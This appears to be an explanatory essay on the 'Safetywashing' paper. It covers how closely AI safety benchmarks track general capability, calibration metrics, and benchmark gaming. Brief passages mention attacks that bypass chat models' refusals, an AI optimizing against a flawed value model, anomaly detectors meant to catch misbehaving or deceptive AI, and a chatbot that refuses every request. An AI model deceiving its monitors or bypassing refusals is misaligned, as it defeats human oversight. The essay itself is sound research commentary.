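The Spearman correlation compares only the order of the models. It is 100% if capability and safety scores rank the models in the same order, and −100% if one order is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues rescored the safety benchmarks where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

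In their main analysis of 26 chat models, one capability score captured about 71% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks. Pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%, so a safety benchmark with a figure that high is hard to distinguish from another capability test. They counted anything below 40% as low. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
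|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions about people | 33.2% |
| HarmBench with GCG | Resisting text designed to bypass refusals | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical behavior in text games | −49.9% |
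| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −87.5% |

"Safetywashing" concludes that around half of the safety benchmarks it examines are closely tied to general capability and training compute. These include ETHICS, one of Hendrycks's own benchmarks.

A strongly negative correlation, unlike a low one, means that a test still tracks capability, but in reverse. WMDP counts correct answers about dangerous subjects as unsafe, so its correlation is −87.5% mostly because more capable models know more. The test is hard to use for safetywashing because a developer can't improve the score simply by training a larger model.

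### ImageNet-A and general progress

Ren and colleagues included two robustness tests for image classifiers: ImageNet-A and projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that builds an adversarial image through many small changes to the pixels. For these tests, they measured capability by ordinary ImageNet accuracy rather than by a principal component.

The correlation with ImageNet accuracy was 97.9% for ImageNet-A and −41.8% for PGD. Ren and colleagues suggest that ImageNet-A may have measured something distinct in earlier models but had become nearly indistinguishable from general performance. This fits its history, since later networks, many of them larger or trained on far more data, got more and more of the photographs right. If a test is built from the failures of current models, the next models will probably do better on it, unless general progress doesn't fix the cause of those failures.

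Even with a correlation of 97.9%, individual models can be exceptions. The paper lists 63 models for the ImageNet-A comparison. If 62 of them were in the same order on both tests and one ranked 29 places higher on ImageNet-A than on ordinary accuracy, the correlation would still be 97.9%. Such exceptions do occur. CLIP, for example, scores far higher on ImageNet-A than a ResNet-152 with slightly better ordinary accuracy. Effective robustness is a better way to find them because it measures how far each model is from the trend.

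The contrast with PGD is also less clear than it looks, because the two figures come from different sets of models. Most models in the PGD comparison are ResNets trained against attacks of various strengths. Stronger adversarial training tends to improve resistance to attacks and lower ordinary accuracy, so the choice of models probably contributes to the negative correlation. The correlation does not show how PGD scores would change if developers only made ordinary networks larger.

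### The same calculation for ImageNet-C

Ren and colleagues did not include ImageNet-C or ImageNet-R in their analysis. They also left out anomaly detection, along with other areas that they said lacked well-established benchmarks. That is a disappointing result for the softmax baseline paper, which had aimed eight years earlier to designate standard tasks and measures.

The scores that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019 allow a rough calculation for ImageNet-C. The table gives the Spearman correlation between accuracy on clean images and each of its two scores, reversed so that higher means more robust:

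| Networks | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, three VGG networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 | 94% | −20% |
| The same six, two DenseNets and two ResNeXts | 97% | 71% |

By this measure, mCE follows ordinary accuracy almost as closely as ImageNet-A does. Relative mCE, which subtracts each network's error on clean images, was barely correlated with accuracy among the six older designs. Adding four newer networks raised the correlation to 71%, above the average correlation between pairs of language capability benchmarks. With only ten networks, these figures are very uncertain, but they illustrate that the correlation for any benchmark depends on which models are included. A benchmark that passes this test can therefore fail it when newer models are added.

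Ren and colleagues mention ImageNet-C in their discussion. They credit early research on corruptions with proposing metrics that controlled for capability, probably meaning relative mCE, and complain that later work, such as the CLIP paper, moved away from these metrics. They see this as evidence that rules about how to use a benchmark are weak, because researchers can ignore them. However, relative mCE favors weak classifiers, so researchers had good reasons to want a different metric.

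### Building the control into the metric

Instead of relying on such rules, Ren and colleagues recommend metrics that separate safety from capability by design. Their main example is calibration, which means how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and what happened. If $C$ is the model's confidence and $a(C)$ is its accuracy when it has that confidence, they split the score into two parts:

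$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(a(C)-C)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[a(C)(1-a(C))\big]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

Lower is better for both. Suppose one model always gives 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time, while another always gives 95% and is right 95% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first part of each Brier score is zero. The second part is 0.21 for the first model and 0.0475 for the other, so the other model gets a much better Brier score just by being more accurate.

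The measurements support this. Across image classifiers, the correlation between accuracy and calibration was 98.5% when calibration was measured by the Brier score and 15.2% when it was measured by the root mean square (RMS) calibration error, which uses only the first part. For chat models, the figures were 95.5% and 20.1%. In 2022, Hendrycks had already advised safety researchers not to use the Brier score as their main measure of calibration.

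This recommendation partly conflicts with *Devising ML Metrics*, a Center for AI Safety guide that favors standard metrics such as accuracy because researchers understand them immediately. Relative mCE and RMS calibration error need more explanation, so a benchmark that follows the 2024 recommendation may attract fewer users.

Fixed tests raise a similar conflict. The guide recommends that benchmarks rarely change, but Ren and colleagues suggest that fixed adversarial datasets may be easier to use for safetywashing than attacks that adapt to each model. One compromise is to fix the procedure and let the examples vary. PGD does this by building new images for every network, and the softmax baseline was similar in that researchers were to compute the MSP on their own classifier.

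### Whether a correlated benchmark is still useful

The criticism that these benchmarks mostly reward capability applies most strongly to claims based on comparing different models. If a company releases a larger model and reports a higher ImageNet-A score, the score is weak evidence of any special effort to make the model robust. Ren and colleagues add that researchers should work on problems that will remain as models grow, and leave the rest to general progress.

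But a correlation across models doesn't show that only general progress can raise the score. DeepAugment and AugMix, for example, made a ResNet-50 much better on ImageNet-R but hardly changed its ordinary accuracy. So a benchmark that can't show that a new model is unusually safe can still be a good test of training methods, if researchers keep the network the same. Ren and colleagues accept that keeping the network the same is common in OOD detection, but expect this practice to break down if a correlated benchmark becomes popular enough.

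Hendrycks and Woodside wrote in their 2022 posts that general progress helps OOD detectors somewhat, but predicted that even perfect accuracy on ordinary inputs would not come close to solving the problem. Vaze and colleagues had found correlations of 0.63 to 0.95 between accuracy and the detection of new classes, all well above the 40% that *Safetywashing* counts as low, though the methods and models differ. The prediction could still be right, because better classifiers may nearly always be better detectors and yet miss many unfamiliar inputs even when they make no errors on ordinary ones.

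### The distance from a blurry photograph to a catastrophe

Hendrycks and Woodside mainly use adversarial robustness to explain how research on tasks like recognizing a goldfish in fog could help prevent a disaster caused by AI. A future AI system might pursue a goal set by a second network, which scores how well each outcome matches human values. If the system searches hard for high scores, it may find outcomes that the second network rates highly by mistake, much as an attacker finds adversarial images. Unless the second network is robust to this search, the system will pursue those mistakenly rated outcomes.

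This is an argument about the worst case, so it supports tests like PGD much more than it supports ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich designed to measure average performance. ImageNet-A is a little closer to a worst-case test because its photographs were selected to cause errors, but nobody searches for new errors in each model tested. The case for ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R has to rest mainly on the need to cope with unexpected events, but *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* calls for stranger and more extreme events than fog, blur or embroidery.

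Hendrycks later became skeptical of purely verbal arguments like this. *Safetywashing* includes lists he wrote of "dubious" arguments for and against most of the areas of safety research it covers. One of these arguments is that networks standing in for human values need to be robust to optimization. The paper objects that such arguments are a poor guide to whether a benchmark measures something separate from capability, not that they are all false. In this case, the measurements broadly agreed with what he and Woodside had written in 2022, that general progress barely helps adversarial robustness. The correlations with capability were negative for PGD and for all three ways of bypassing a chat model's refusals.

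Anomaly detection has a more direct connection to catastrophic risk. The 2022 post imagines a detector that watches for AI systems behaving in unexpected ways and warns people early enough to stop them. It also lists several criticisms of this idea:

- The warning may come too late, when nobody can stop the system.
- Detection does not make the system any less dangerous in itself.
- Better detection could help totalitarian governments.
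- More intelligent models may find anomalies easy to detect without special research.

Hendrycks and Woodside directly answer only the last of these criticisms. They doubt that even a superintelligent system could spot every rare event as it begins, or every malicious person who uses a new strategy. The first criticism seems the most serious, and it can't be answered with the image tests. A high AUROC does not show that a warning would leave enough time to act. A score on photographs is also weak evidence that the same method would recognize deception by an AI agent.

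The post also argues that working on adversarial robustness helps build a community of safety researchers. On that view, a test can be valuable even if its images have little to do with a catastrophe, because it gives researchers experience with related problems. The post says anomaly detection had many researchers by 2022, after years of community building. It would be hard to show how many of them later worked on catastrophic risks, or how many would have done so anyway.

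### Gaming, with and without cheating

*Devising ML Metrics* accepts that researchers can game any benchmark by exploiting its peculiarities. The Center for AI Safety recommends varied data, peer review and continued research by the people who built the test. It also warns that solving a benchmark does not mean solving the underlying problem, and that new benchmarks may be needed to expose the gaps.

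The ImageNet-C paper's rule against training on the test corruptions wasn't enough. Researchers could follow it and still train on images that resembled those corruptions, without intending to cheat. Mintun and colleagues built a second set of corruptions to expose this, which is the kind of follow-up the guide recommends.

A company can safetywash without a special training method, by choosing a benchmark on which its larger models already do better and calling the result a safety improvement. Ren and colleagues give an example from BBQ, a test of social bias. Some of its questions leave the answer open, to test whether the model falls back on stereotypes, while others give enough information to answer correctly. BBQ includes the second kind for comparison, and scores on those questions had a 76.8% correlation with capability. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported these scores as a safety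 metric.

Ren and colleagues propose publishing the correlation with each new benchmark, which would make this kind of claim easier to challenge. They acknowledge that this would not show that the remaining benchmarks are good. A test that produces random scores would have a correlation near zero, and a chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect score for resisting harmful ones.
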